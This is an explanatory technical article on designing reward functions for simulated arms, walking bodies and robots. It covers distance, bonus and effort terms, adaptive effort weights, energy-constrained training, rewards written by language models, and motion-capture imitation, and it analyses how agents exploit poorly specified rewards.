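Selder and colleagues compared rewards in three tasks:

- **Button pressing:** A display shows one of four colours, and the agent has four seconds to press the matching button hard enough. Then the next trial begins. An episode has ten trials.
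- **Pointing:** The agent has to hold its fingertip inside a virtual sphere for half a second. The time limit and the number of trials are the same.
- **Tracking:** The agent has to keep its fingertip inside a moving sphere for ten seconds.

### Three distance functions and four effort models

The reward at each step is

$$r = w_{\text{bonus}} f_{\text{bonus}} - w_{\text{distance}} f_{\text{distance}} - w_{\text{effort}} f_{\text{effort}}$$

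The task bonus $f_{\text{bonus}}$ is 1 when the agent reaches a goal state, such as a correctly pressed button, and 0 otherwise. The guiding term $f_{\text{distance}}$ depends on the distance $d$ in metres between the index finger and the target. Selder and colleagues tried three versions of this term, which differ in how much the agent gains by moving closer.

| Distance function | Formula | Gain per step from moving from 50 to 40 cm | Gain per step from moving from 2 to 1 cm |
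|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | $d$ | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Squared | $d^2$ | 0.09 | 0.0003 |
| Exponential | $(1-e^{-10d})/10$ | 0.001 | 0.009 |

The squared function gives the agent a strong incentive to start a reach but almost none to finish it. The exponential function does the opposite, and its penalty never exceeds 0.1 per step.

The effort term had four models. In the formulas, $u$ is the list of muscle commands, and the coefficients $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ weight the parts of a model relative to each other.

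- **DC** penalises only large muscle commands: $c_1\lVert u\rVert^2$.
- **CTC** adds a penalty on rapid changes in the torque $\tau$ that the muscles apply to the joints: $c_1\lVert u\rVert^2 + c_2\lVert\dot\tau\rVert^2$.
- **JAC** adds a penalty on the acceleration $\ddot q$ of the joints: $c_1\lVert u\rVert^2 + c_2\lVert\ddot q\rVert^2$.
- **EJK** is a weighted average of three penalties, on the mean muscle command, on jerk, and on the mechanical work of the shoulder and elbow.

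All four penalise muscle activity, whereas the energy model of walking needs only the walker's velocity and acceleration. CTC comes from a study in which changes in torque best explained the timing of real hand movements, while JAC best explained mid-air pointing in a later comparison. For the button task, Selder and colleagues gave the jerk penalty in EJK eight times the coefficient of the other two penalties.

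### What each combination produced

| Terms in the reward | Button pressing | Pointing | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | presses mostly one button | reaches only nearby targets | follows accurately |
| Distance | touches buttons from the side | hovers at the edge of the sphere | stays close but trembles |
| Effort and bonus | does not move | does not move | stays close, except with JAC |
| Distance and effort | touches from the side or stops short | hovers or stops short | stays close in most cases |
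| Distance and bonus | near-perfect success | at least 90% success | stays close but sometimes slips out |
| All three | near-perfect, except with some uses of JAC and CTC | succeeds, with some exceptions | stays close, with some exceptions |

With only the bonus, the agent in the button task learned to press the green button most of the time and waved its arm when the display showed another colour. Green was presumably the button that random movements hit most often. The agent's success rate stayed below 25%. Raising the bonus weight from 8 to 50 did not help, because an agent that never presses the red button never receives the bonus for it. Similarly, the agent in the pointing task learned to reach only targets near its starting position.

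The agent did worse when an effort term was added to the bonus. Selder and colleagues tested the button task with EJK and bonus weights of 1, 8 and 50, and the arm never started to move. Like the pedestrians that stood still to save energy, the agent is penalized for every movement before it has discovered the reward that movement can bring.

The distance term solved this problem. The agents learned to recognise the right button and move towards it, but without a bonus they touched it from the side and didn't press it. With both distance and bonus, they succeeded almost every time. Under the squared and exponential functions, however, they pressed the red button with the lowest segment of the index finger, next to the back of the hand, and often needed several attempts. This segment is part of the finger whose distance counts, and the bonus is the same whichever part of the hand presses,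 so a clumsy press lowers the reward only by taking longer. Under the absolute function, the agents used the fingertip.

The distance function mattered more once an effort term was present. With the absolute function, agents succeeded in at least 96% of trials under every effort model. With the exponential function, agents with the JAC and CTC effort models did worse. In a smaller study, *What Makes a Model Breathe?* (March 2025), Selder, Fischer and colleagues describe a CTC agent that stayed at the lower two buttons and never pressed the upper two. They suspected that only the absolute function gave it just enough incentive to leave. The formulas support this. If the finger rests on one button and the next is 20 centimetres away, the distance penalty for staying put is 0.2 per step under the absolute function, 0.09 under the exponential one and 0.04 under the squared one.

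The squared function also made successful agents considerably slower, probably because it gives little extra reward for closing the last few centimetres. Agents without an effort term were not consistently faster than agents with one.

### Why touching a button can be as good as pressing it

In the March paper, Selder and colleagues explain the side contacts by saying that the agent is stuck in a strategy that maximises the distance reward but does not end the episode early, so the total return is lower than it could be.

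But the reward as written may give the agent no reason to press. If touching the side brings the measured distance to zero, the agent can wait there without penalty. Each trial ends with a press or after four seconds, and the episode has ten trials either way, so the agent has to approach ten buttons whether or not it presses them. Pressing only makes the next approach, and its penalty, come sooner, so discounting makes waiting slightly better.

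Pressing has an advantage only if the finger cannot get quite close enough from the side. Even then the incentive is weak, because waiting for three seconds at a distance of one centimetre, with 20 steps per second, reduces the total reward by only about 0.6 under the exponential function. Pressing also requires force in the right direction. A task bonus adds a direct incentive to press, but its weight must be large enough. Agents with a bonus weight of 0.25 still mostly failed to press, while a weight of 0.5 was enough.

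The hovering in the pointing task has a similar cause. The distance is nearly the same whether the fingertip is just outside the sphere or just inside it, so the distance term does not reflect the requirement to stay inside for half a second.

*MyoInteract* (Bhattarai, Selder and colleagues, 2026), a faster framework from the same group, uses a distance term that prevents the agent from waiting without penalty. The term adds the distance from the fingertip to the current target and the distances between all the remaining targets. An agent that lingers at the first button therefore keeps incurring a penalty for the whole route ahead, and completing the button lets it start to shorten that route. The framework also gives one bonus for each target and another for finishing the sequence.

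### How much the weights matter

For the button task, Selder and colleagues started with a weight of 8 on the bonus and 1 each on the exponential distance and effort terms, then changed one weight at a time.

Without an effort term, every bonus weight from 0.5 to 100 led to 100% success. Larger bonuses slowed training, which took 12 million steps with a weight of 8, 17 million with 50 and 24 million with 100. A large, rare reward makes the return vary more between attempts, which may make it harder for the agent to tell which movements helped.

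Without an effort term, distance weights from 0.1 to 10 also made little difference to success. This overlaps with the earlier finding on bonuses, because combining these weights with a bonus of 8 gives the same ratios as combining a distance weight of 1 with bonuses from 80 down to 0.8, all within the range that had already worked. At the lowest distance weights, the presses with the back of the hand returned, and completion times were longer as a result.

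Effort weights needed more care. The tests ran from 0.05 to 20:

- Below 0.2, agents tended to keep clumsy habits. One still struggled at times with the red button.
- From about 2, success fell for some effort models.
- Above 10, agents with JAC, CTC or EJK failed, or pressed only the button closest to where the arm started.

The way an agent fails depends on what its effort model penalises. Without a bonus and with a high effort weight, the CTC agent barely moved. JAC penalises joint acceleration, and its agent raised its arm but kept it stretched out. The DC agent bent its arm and lifted it, but stopped below the buttons. The balance of terms within a model also matters. When Selder and colleagues raised the acceleration coefficient in JAC tenfold in the March experiments, the agent placed its hand near the centre of the four buttons and pressed only one. In that position the hand is never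 very far from any button, so the agent can keep the distance penalty moderate with hardly any acceleration.

DC tolerated changes in its weight best, so Selder and colleagues used it in their later typing test. But an effort weight of 1 gives a different amount of penalty in each model, because the team took the coefficients from earlier studies and adjusted them in pilot runs. With the standard settings in the March paper, the same muscle commands receive less than a quarter as much penalty under DC as under CTC, even without counting CTC's penalty on torque. DC may therefore tolerate a large increase in weight partly because its penalty is smaller to begin with.

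Selder and colleagues conclude that designers can succeed with a fairly wide range of reward weights. The evidence is good for success rates in the button task, at least without an effort term. It is weaker for how the movement looks, because an agent that hits a button with the back of its hand after several attempts can still count as fully successful.

### A bonus at every step

In the tracking task, the agent receives the bonus at every step in which its fingertip is inside the sphere, so a weight that suits the button task is far too large. With a weight of 8 and 20 steps per second, ten seconds of perfect tracking earn 1,600, while ten correct presses in the button task earn 80. The exponential distance penalty adds up to at most 20 over the same ten seconds, so it hardly affects the total. With a weight of 0.5, perfect tracking earns 100, about as much as the ten presses.

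The experiments fit this calculation. Bonus weights between 0.125 and 1 gave good tracking, but a weight of 8 gave worse results than no bonus. Selder and colleagues suggest that the larger accumulated sum caused this.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because the agent trained with only a bonus had no distance term at all and still followed the target accurately. A bonus at every step can also guide the agent, which needs to be inside the sphere only briefly to receive its first reward and can then learn to stay longer. The problem may come from combining two guiding terms of very different size, or from the effect of large rewards on training. The accurate bonus-only agent came from a single training run, so its result may also have been luck.

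### Typing and remote control

To test their conclusions on new tasks, Selder and colleagues trained agents to type on a physical keyboard. The agent receives the position of the next key and has three seconds to press it. They trained one hand, added a mirrored second hand, and measured the share of wrong characters over 500 short phrases.

Since a correct press ends the episode, Selder and colleagues chose a large bonus weight of 30. With this bonus and a distance term, the error rate was at most 10% after two million training steps. Hetzel and colleagues had earlier needed five million steps and a two-stage curriculum to get below 10%. Adding the DC effort term at its usual weight of 1 did not improve accuracy, but the error rate stayed below 20%, which Selder and colleagues also count as a success.

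The agent got more than 75% of the characters wrong with only the bonus or only the distance term. With only the bonus, it moved arbitrarily. With only the distance term, it went to the right key but sometimes tried to press it from below. The distance term does not distinguish this from pressing from above, since a finger under a key can be as close to it as a finger on top.

In the other test, the agent had to drive a toy car into a marked area by tilting a joystick. Two distance terms guided the agent, one from the fingertip to the joystick and one from the car to the area. The car could stay in the area and earn the bonus repeatedly, so Selder and colleagues gave the bonus a weight of only 1.

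| Terms in the reward | Success |
|---|---|
| Distances and bonus for the car | 100% |
| The same, with a second bonus for touching the joystick | 100% |
| Distances only | 40% |
| Bonuses only | 0% |

The second bonus made the car reach the area slightly faster. Without any bonus, the agent could not control the joystick reliably enough to steer the car into the area. Each agent had only ten test episodes, but the differences are large.

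### The guidelines and how they changed

The experiments led to five guidelines, which designers should follow in order:

1. Add a guiding term, such as the distance to the target.
2. Add a task bonus.
3. Adjust the bonus weight. If the bonus ends the trial, raise it when the agent reaches the target without completing the task, and lower it when training takes too long. If the agent can earn the bonus repeatedly, keep it small.
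4. Try the reward without an effort term first, and add one if the arm trembles or moves erratically.
5. Balance effort against distance. Lower the effort weight or raise the distance weight if the agent does not approach the target, and do the opposite if its movement is unstable.

The March paper had four guidelines, based on 60 policies for the button task alone. It called the completion bonus the fundamental element of the reward and recommended a guiding term only for complex tasks. The later paper puts the guiding term first and recommends it for every task. One reason to do so is that the bonus was mostly unnecessary in the tracking task once the reward included a distance term. Its third guideline is new, because only the later experiments included a repeated bonus. The March paper also advised designers to change only the effort weight, while the later one treats effort and distance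 as a pair.

Small targets may need different advice. In *Increasing Interaction Fidelity*, Miazga and Ebel (2025) note that the pointing targets in User-in-the-Box had radii of 5 to 15 centimetres, while the diagonal of an iPhone 16 is 15.5 centimetres. They trained an agent to touch targets with a radius of 1.5 millimetres, starting with a simple reward that penalised wrong touches. They added penalties on jerk and muscle effort once the agent had made progress. They report that the agent failed to learn anything useful without these stages. Similarly, the simulated pedestrians learned to reach their goals before the full energy penalty applied.

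The best agent reached all targets, while an agent that had the early reward throughout and no curriculum reached 64%. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the curriculum also made the targets harder step by step. Episodes also counted as successful despite many mistakes, and the best agent touched outside the target about eight times in an average successful episode, which lasted only 1.4 seconds.

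### How well the movements match those of people

Selder and colleagues first trained seven policies with each reward in the button task, each from a different starting network. The results varied little in most settings, so they later used three runs for rewards without a bonus and one for rewards without a distance term. In the other main tasks, they used three runs per reward, or one if the reward had no distance term. They tested each policy in five episodes.

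The finding that the bonus alone fails in the button task is therefore based on single runs, but the failure occurred with several weights and again in pointing, typing and driving. Smaller differences are less certain. In March, the exponential distance function had the highest success rates in most conditions, but in the later paper the absolute function did best across all effort models.

A larger weakness is that success rates and completion times show whether the agent can do the task, but Selder and colleagues judged whether it moves like a person mainly by watching videos of the trained agents. They acknowledge that this is subjective and call for quantitative measures. In pointing and tracking, they saw no irregularities that required an effort term, but a person might still have used a different posture or different muscles.

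*MyoInteract* checks its trained arm against Fitts' law, a well-established finding that the time people take to reach a target increases linearly with an index of difficulty, which is higher for targets that are farther away or smaller. A straight line explained 89% of the variation in the arm's average movement times ($R^2 = 0.89$), and the finger's speed followed the bell-shaped curve typical of human reaches. This is useful evidence, but an arm much slower than a human one could also produce a straight line. The reward also included an effort term on squared muscle commands, so the result does not show that effort terms are unnecessary.

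The framework makes such checks much faster. On the same computer, it cut training time for the standard pointing task from 6.9 hours to about 36 minutes. It also plots each reward term separately during training, so a designer can see whether an agent is neglecting the task to save effort. Bhattarai and colleagues still warn that poorly balanced weights can slow training or produce unintended behaviour. In their workshop with 12 researchers, most participants were satisfied with the agents they trained, but several wanted to change the reward weights to make the movements less jittery or more natural.

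Whether the reward needs an effort term also depends on what the designer wants to measure. Any successful movement may be enough to test whether a user can reach a button. But one of the main uses of these arms is to estimate how tiring an interface is. Without a penalty for muscle activity, training doesn't favor the less tiring of two successful movements, so the agent's muscle activity could be a poor guide to how much effort a person would need.

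## Walking and running bodies with a penalty on effort

Unlike a simulated arm, a whole body can fall over, and it can reach a given speed with many gaits that no person would use. Designers have long relied on an effort term to select the human-like gaits. The arm experiments suggested that this term is often optional for pointing and pressing. In walking it matters more, and its weight is harder to choose.

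### What bodies do for speed alone

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims bred virtual creatures by simulated evolution, which keeps the highest-scoring bodies and varies them. He scored the creatures on speed, and some evolved tall, rigid bodies that toppled over, while others added a somersault to the fall. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of researchers' anecdotes by Lehman and colleagues, recounts the experiment. A tall body has stored energy that turns into speed as it falls. The centre of a rigid pole two metres tall reaches a horizontal speed of about 1.5 metres per second as it topples, and this speed increases with the square root of the height. Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

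Heess and colleagues used reinforcement learning on bodies of fixed shape in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017). They mainly rewarded forward progress, with small extra terms. The humanoid learned to run and get past obstacles, but it flailed its arms. The arms had little effect on the reward as long as the body stayed up and moved forward.

A body can also move quickly in ways that would injure a person. In *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations*, Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2023) trained human models with simulated muscles to run as fast as possible. They rewarded forward speed and penalised straining the joints and landing hard, but included no effort term. The agents often crossed their legs, knocked them together and hopped. Leg collisions did not affect the reward, so the team added a penalty for them.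 The fastest runs of the four models then ranged from 5.0 to 6.5 metres per second, though one model still swung its torso strongly from side to side.

### Why designers expected effort to help

People walk economically, and earlier simulations that minimised energy had reproduced natural walking. Those simulations either planned one movement in advance or used controllers modelled on reflexes. It seemed reasonable to expect that reinforcement learning with the same aim would find the same gaits. Among gaits at 1.2 metres per second, an effort term gives the highest reward to the one that uses the least effort, and flailing arms use effort without adding speed. Fu and colleagues reported in 2021 that legged robots trained to save energy developed gaits like those of animals.

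The usual reward is a weighted sum of two parts:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{energy}}$$

Here $r_{\text{energy}}$ is minus the energy used in the step, and $\lambda$ is its weight. Energy can be defined in several ways. *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* (Peri, Perincherry and colleagues, 2025) uses the sum of the absolute torques at all the motors. The obvious alternative is mechanical power, which is torque times the speed of rotation, but this is zero when a robot holds a crouch, even though its motors draw current the whole time.

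### One weight, three tasks

Peri and colleagues measured how much $\lambda$ matters. On a task in which a simulated dog has to run, weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01 led to similar task rewards but different amounts of torque. At 0.1 the dog crawled, though the same weight worked well when it only had to walk. For a humanoid that had to sit, 0.01 and 0.1 were equally good for both the task and energy.

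A simple calculation explains the difference. Suppose an agent can do a task properly or lazily. Doing it properly adds $\Delta r$ to the task reward at each step and uses $\Delta e$ more energy. It pays only if

$$\lambda < \frac{\Delta r}{\Delta e}$$

Suppose the proper gait earns 0.8 more task reward than crawling at both walking and running speeds, but uses 3 more units of torque for walking and 12 more for running. The proper gait then earns more total reward only if the weight on the effort penalty is below about 0.27 for walking and 0.07 for running. With a weight of 0.1, the dog walks when it should, but it crawls instead of running.

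A very small weight would be safe for both tasks, but it would hardly save any energy. At $\lambda = 0.001$, cutting 3 units of wasted torque adds only 0.003 to the reward at each step, which is easily lost in the random variation of training. The right weight also depends on the body and on whether the formula uses torque, squared torque or watts, so a value from one paper is a poor guide for another robot.

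If the numbers are like those in the example, crawling is the best policy under the weighted sum, so longer training would not remove it. The pedestrians that stood still when their goal was close, by contrast, did so only because their training had stalled.

### Treating the task as a constraint

Designers usually want the robot to do the task as well as possible and to use no more energy than that requires, so they would not give up any speed to save energy. *Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy*, by Mahankali, Lee and colleagues, presents a method that minimises energy, subject to the condition that the task reward is as high as any policy can make it.

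Nobody knows the highest possible task reward in advance, so the method trains two policies side by side:

1. The first policy learns from both objectives, with a weight $\alpha$ on the task.
2. The second learns from the task reward alone and shows what is achievable.
3. If the first policy earns less task reward than the second, $\alpha$ rises. If it keeps up, $\alpha$ can fall, and energy counts for more.

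Mahankali and colleagues tested the constrained method on a simulated four-legged robot and compared it with nine fixed values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.02. On flat ground it tracked the commanded speed better than every fixed weight. It used somewhat more energy than the best fixed weight, 0.005, at low speeds and about the same at higher ones. On rough ground it did better on the task than that weight from 0.4 metres per second upwards, and used less energy.

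The constrained method also beat the policy trained on the task reward alone, which should be impossible if that policy had reached its optimum, so ordinary training must have stalled. On rough ground, ordinary training did badly without an energy term, so the penalty helped the robot learn. Mahankali and colleagues suggest that the penalty may improve exploration or make it easier to tell which actions helped. Some of the constrained method's advantage may therefore come from better training rather than a better balance between the objectives. The method also still needs some tuning, since its starting weight was 0.005 on flat ground and 0.0002 on rough ground.

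The opposite happened with the pedestrians and the arm, where including an effort term from the start could stop learning altogether. The robot likely avoids this problem because it earns a graded reward for its speed at every step, so it doesn't have to find a distant bonus by chance before it can learn.

Mahankali and colleagues also foresaw an exploit. If a robot is penalized for energy at every step, it can reduce the total penalty by ending the episode early, for example by falling. On flat ground, perfect tracking earns a reward of 1.5 per step. With an energy weight of 0.005, the penalty exceeds this reward when the robot draws more than 300 watts, and each further step then lowers its return. They therefore subtracted 200 watts from the measured power as a bonus for surviving, which raises the limit to 500 watts. The bonus is even more important for an untrained robot that thrashes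 about and earns almost no tracking reward.

### Removing the part that conflicts

Peri and colleagues get by with one policy. Their method, PEGrad, changes the way each training step combines the two objectives.

Training repeatedly nudges the numbers in the policy network in some direction. Let $t$ be the direction that improves the task reward fastest and $e$ the direction that reduces energy fastest. PEGrad estimates the two separately and then does the following:

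1. It removes from $e$ the part that lies along $t$:
$$e_\perp = e - \frac{t \cdot e}{t \cdot t}\, t$$
2. If $e_\perp$ is longer than $t$, it shortens $e_\perp$ to the same length.
3. It nudges the network along $t + e_\perp$.

Suppose a network has two parameters, with a task direction $t = (2, 0)$ and an energy direction $e = (-3, 4)$. Adding them with equal weight gives $(-1, 4)$, which worsens task performance. PEGrad removes the conflicting part of $e$, leaving $(0, 4)$, shortens this to $(0, 2)$, and adds it to $t$ to move along $(2, 2)$. Task performance improves as fast as it would without the energy objective, and energy use still falls.

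The method also changes where training can stop. With a fixed weight, training stops when $t + \lambda e = 0$, even if the task reward could still increase, because the energy term cancels the task term. In PEGrad the two parts are at right angles and cannot cancel, so training cannot stop while a small change would still improve the task reward. This holds only for small steps, and the policy can still get stuck in a local optimum of the task itself.

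Across ten simulated tasks, PEGrad used 64% less energy on average than training without a proper energy term, at a similar task reward. Fixed penalty weights are a stronger baseline, but in four of the six dog and quadruped tasks, PEGrad reached combinations of reward and torque that none of the tested weights reached. However, Peri and colleagues tested only four nonzero weights and trained three times per setting.

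Peri and colleagues also tested a variant of an older method that removes the conflicting part only when the task and energy directions oppose each other, and that doesn't limit the length of the energy part. The humanoids trained this way fell down and barely used their motors. Peri and colleagues suspect that the missing limit caused this. If so, PEGrad's second step, which imposes the limit, matters as much as its first. The second step is also a kind of exchange rate, because it keeps the energy part of each update no larger than the task part.

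The test on a real four-legged robot, where one controller had to both stand and walk, fits the argument about a single weight. A carefully tuned fixed weight did as well as PEGrad for standing, but the robot drew about 20% less current with PEGrad when walking. Both versions also included a reward for imitating recorded motion from the manufacturer's controller.

Peri and colleagues added those recordings because the robot had developed odd gaits without them. One policy raised the body as high as it would go and took short, rapid steps. A straight leg needs little joint torque to carry weight, which is why standing is easier than holding a squat. Another policy walked on two legs and dragged the other two. When the team added a penalty for asymmetry, the robot hopped. All these gaits could score well on the task. PEGrad protects the task reward as written, which doesn't include requirements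 the designers left out.

### Muscles, locked knees and a penalty for pain

In simulations by Schumacher and colleagues, agents with human-like legs saved effort by overextending their knees, in a way that would damage a real joint. Keeping a knee from buckling normally takes muscle activity, but a knee bent backwards as far as it can go rests against its joint limit, which carries the load instead.

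Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of natural and robust bipedal walking*, the journal version of the study, set out a reward with three parts, for speed, effort and "pain":

$$r = r_{\text{vel}} - c_{\text{effort}} - c_{\text{pain}}$$

The speed term is 1 at or above 1.2 metres per second and falls smoothly below that. Standing still earns about 0.24 and walking at 1 metre per second earns 0.96. The term doesn't penalise speeds above 1.2 metres per second, since the effort term already discourages them.

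The pain term penalises the torque a joint exerts against its limit and any force between the feet and the ground above 1.2 times body weight. Both amounts are close to zero in normal walking, so the term removes the locked knee without biasing a healthy gait.

The effort term itself has three components:

$$c_{\text{effort}} = \alpha A + w_1 D + w_2 N$$

$A$ is the sum of the cubes of all muscle activities, $D$ is the average squared change in the muscle commands since the previous step, and $N$ is the number of muscles that are more than 15% active. Penalising $A$ encourages the agent to share the load between muscles, because one muscle at half strength adds 0.125 to the sum, while two at quarter strength add only about 0.03 together. Penalising $N$ has the opposite effect, encouraging the agent to use few muscles. Schumacher and colleagues expected not to need $N$, but in practice they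 did.

The published weights are 0.097 for sudden changes, 1.579 for each active muscle, 0.131 for joint limits and 0.073 for hard landings. If the training code used these weights unchanged, a single active muscle would cancel the whole speed reward, so the code presumably scales the terms further.

### An effort weight that follows performance

The weight $\alpha$ on muscle activity caused the most trouble. A value high enough to produce efficient walking late in training made performance collapse when used from the start. Schumacher and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to keep its muscles inactive before it discovered how much reward walking could bring. The arm that never moved probably had the same problem.

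Their solution raises the weight only as fast as the agent can cope with. It starts at zero, and after every episode the algorithm updates a running average of the speed reward and checks it against a threshold:

- If the average has been above the threshold for some time, $\alpha$ rises by a small step.
- If the average is below the threshold, $\alpha$ falls by the same step. (The algorithm box in the journal version prints a plus sign here, but its text and the 2023 preprint both describe a decrease.)
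- If the average has only recently risen above the threshold, $\alpha$ stays where it is and the step shrinks by 10%.

Shrinking the step keeps the weight $\alpha$ from oscillating forever. The same rules produced a different schedule for each body. With the simple bodies, $\alpha$ rose quickly and the step shrank only once or twice. With the complex ones, walking collapsed many times before the step was small enough, and $\alpha$ levelled off at a lower value.

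The algorithm also learns from stored experience, and rewards stored earlier would contain an outdated effort weight. Schumacher and colleagues therefore recalculate the effort penalty whenever they reuse a stored step.

The designer still has to choose the threshold, but this is easier than choosing $\lambda$. The threshold is how well the agent must walk before saving effort matters, which a designer can check. The method of Mahankali and colleagues has no such threshold and always requires the best possible performance. That suits a robot that should track a command exactly, but a person walking home doesn't need that precision.

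### How close the gaits came to human ones

Schumacher and colleagues compared the simulated hip, knee and ankle angles with recordings of people walking at the same speed. They measured the share of the step cycle in which the simulated angle was within one standard deviation of the human average. They also tested the simulated walkers on ten metres of uneven ground that had not been part of training. For comparison, they included an older reflex-based controller, which worked only with the simplest body.

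| Body and controller | Match with people | Muscle effort | Distance on uneven ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (2D) body, 18 muscles, reflexes | 68% | 0.041 | 2.5 m |
| Same body, reinforcement learning | 67% | 0.013 | 10.4 m |
| 3D body, 22 muscles | 73% | 0.015 | 5.6 m |
| 3D body, 90 muscles | 50% | 0.017 | 10.6 m |
| 3D body, 80 muscles, other simulator | 43% | 0.013 | not tested |

On the simplest body, the learned walker was far more robust than the reflex controller and matched human walking about as well. Learned walkers on the two bodies with the most muscles matched it less closely. The percentages for the learned walkers describe the most human-like policy from ten training runs, and the researchers had tuned the four fixed weights to increase the same match. So although no walker copied a recording during training, human data influenced both the reward weights and the choice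 of policy. The match is also an imperfect measure of how natural a gait looks. Schumacher and colleagues judged the reflex controller more natural than the learned one on the same body, although the two scored almost the same.

The results of removing parts of the reward are more informative because they average all ten runs. The full reward gave the best match. Rewarding only speed, without the pain or effort terms, produced the worst gaits. Without the adaptive part, the walkers used more muscle effort.

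Schumacher and colleagues also tried simpler effort terms suggested by the theory of economical walking, including a constant weight, a model of metabolic energy, and energy per distance travelled. Some of these led to low muscle activity but less human-like movement. They conclude that saving energy may not be enough to produce a human gait when the learning algorithm is this flexible. Earlier methods could search only a narrow range of movements, and that restriction may be partly responsible for the human-like gaits that researchers credited to saving energy.

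The gait also depends on the body model. The 80-muscle and 90-muscle models are about equally complex and had the same reward, but the 80-muscle model swayed sideways and lacked the two peaks of ground force that human steps show. Its simulator uses simpler muscles with rigid tendons, while the 90-muscle model's simulator includes elastic tendons. Adding a reward term against the sway may not help, since Schumacher and colleagues found that penalising torso rotation interfered with saving effort and did not lead to natural movement.

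### Rewards written by language models

Choosing the terms and weights by hand takes many rounds of training and correction. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model to do this work. GPT-4 writes code for several reward functions, and the system trains a policy with each. It then prompts GPT-4 to improve the best reward function, given statistics on every term.

To pick the best reward, Eureka needs a fitness function, a formula that scores the trained behaviour. In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) object that this is circular, because anyone who could write a good formula for human-like driving or walking could have used it to design the reward. Even their own formula for automatically scoring a simulated humanoid would give a very high score to a runner that hopped with crossed legs, because the score is just the average forward speed, or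 zero if the body falls within 1,000 steps.

*STRIDE* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar loop with a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, to make a humanoid robot sprint. It reports an improvement of about 250% over Eureka, and its images show a smoother run. Although the abstract says the method needs no task-specific prompts, the published instructions describe Usain Bolt's running style. They include a knee bend of 90 to 120 degrees as the leg swings forward, a torso tilt of 20 to 25 degrees, steps of 2.5 to 3 metres, and a penalty for incorrect coordination between arms and legs. Much of the human-likeness therefore came from people who knew what a sprint looks like. If Eureka did not receive the same instructions, the reported improvement reflects them as much as the method.

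Repeated revisions did not reliably help. STRIDE's success rate was 0.2 in the first round, 0.5 in the second and 0.3 in the third, and Eureka's went from 0.1 to 0.4 to 0. When a person supplied the starting reward, the rate was 0.7 in every round.

REvolve replaces the fitness formula with human judgement. People watch pairs of short videos, choose the better one and tick boxes for what was good or bad. GPT-4 receives these comments and either changes one term of a successful reward or combines terms from two. Unlike Eureka, which keeps only the best reward, REvolve keeps a varied population. Hazra and colleagues ran seven rounds with 16 rewards each and collected about 1,400 comparisons.

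A new group of people then compared the final policies. The table shows the policies' ratings under Elo, the chess ranking system, in which everyone starts at 1500.

| Origin of the reward | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| None (a human driver) | 1586 | – |
| REvolve with human feedback | 1575 | 1586 |
| REvolve with automatic scoring | 1529 | 1514 |
| Eureka with human feedback | 1499 | 1557 |
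| Eureka with automatic scoring | 1411 | 1434 |
| Human experts | 1397 | 1407 |

A difference of 11 points means that people would prefer the human driver about 52% of the time, so the best simulated driver came close. They would prefer the humanoid from REvolve to the one with the expert reward about 74% of the time. For both methods and both tasks, human feedback led to higher ratings than automatic scoring. The evidence is limited because each method had only two training runs.

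The expert reward for the humanoid was also easy to beat. It gives 15 per step for staying upright and about 3.1 for each metre per second of forward speed. With the simulator's usual limits on motor commands, the effort penalty cannot exceed 0.14 per step, less than 1% of the reward for staying upright. Discounting is also a problem, because with the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, a body that runs at 3 metres per second and falls after 140 steps gets a slightly higher discounted total than one that walks at 1 metre per second and never falls.

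*DriveMind* (2025), a later paper on rewards for driving, warns that searching through generated code can produce rewards that are invalid or fit the test cases too closely. It adds that the automatic version of REvolve could reinforce unintended biases because the system evaluates its own results.

Hazra and colleagues tested their best driving reward by training new policies with it in two new environments. In the one with heavier traffic, the car lasted an average of 135 of 1,000 steps before it crashed or broke the speed limits, while the human driver completed all of them. They suspect that the car's vision system sometimes missed oncoming vehicles. But the car still scored 0.68 on their fitness formula, compared with 0.75 for the human. The formula rewards keeping to the right speed and the middle of the road, and it counts a collision as −1. If the score is an average over the steps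 driven, a crash at the end of a 135-step drive lowers it by only about 0.01.

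## Characters rewarded for resembling recorded human motion

An effort term describes human movement only indirectly, and many low-effort gaits look odd. Recordings of people show the desired movement directly. Animators have large collections of motion capture, which records an actor's joints many times per second, so designers can write a realism term that compares the simulated body with these recordings.

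Reward functions score resemblance to recorded human motion in two main ways. A formula can measure how far the character's pose is from the pose in a particular clip. Or a neural network can learn to distinguish recorded motion from simulated motion, and the character earns reward when the network classifies its motion as recorded.

### Tracking a clip

In *DeepMimic*, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to walk, kick and do backflips from clips of half a second to five seconds. The policy sets a target angle for every joint 30 times per second and observes how far the clip has advanced. At each step, the imitation reward compares the body with the clip's pose at the same moment. The reward has four terms, in which $S$ is the sum of the squared differences.

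| Term | What it compares | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | rotation of each joint, in radians | $e^{-2S}$ | 0.65 |
| Velocity | speed of rotation of each joint | $e^{-0.1S}$ | 0.10 |
| Hands and feet | their positions, in metres | $e^{-40S}$ | 0.15 |
| Centre of mass | its position, in metres | $e^{-10S}$ | 0.10 |

Every term is 1 for a perfect match and approaches 0 as the error grows, at a rate set by the number in the exponent. If one hand is 10 centimetres off and the other hand and the feet are right, the third term is 0.67. At 20 centimetres it is 0.20, and at 50 centimetres it is practically zero. A character whose hand is half a metre off therefore gains almost nothing from this term by moving the hand a little closer.

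The designer has to choose four weights and four exponents. Peng and colleagues used the same values for all their motions, but they acknowledge that choosing the weights takes some care.

### Changing a kick to hit a target

A character that only tracks a clip can't respond to its surroundings. Peng and colleagues therefore added a task reward $r_G$ to the imitation reward $r_I$:

$$r = 0.7\,r_I + 0.3\,r_G$$

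In one task, the character has to hit a randomly placed target with its foot while performing a recorded spin kick. The task reward is $e^{-4d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance in metres from the foot to the target. Once the foot comes within 20 centimetres, the task reward is 1 for the rest of the clip.

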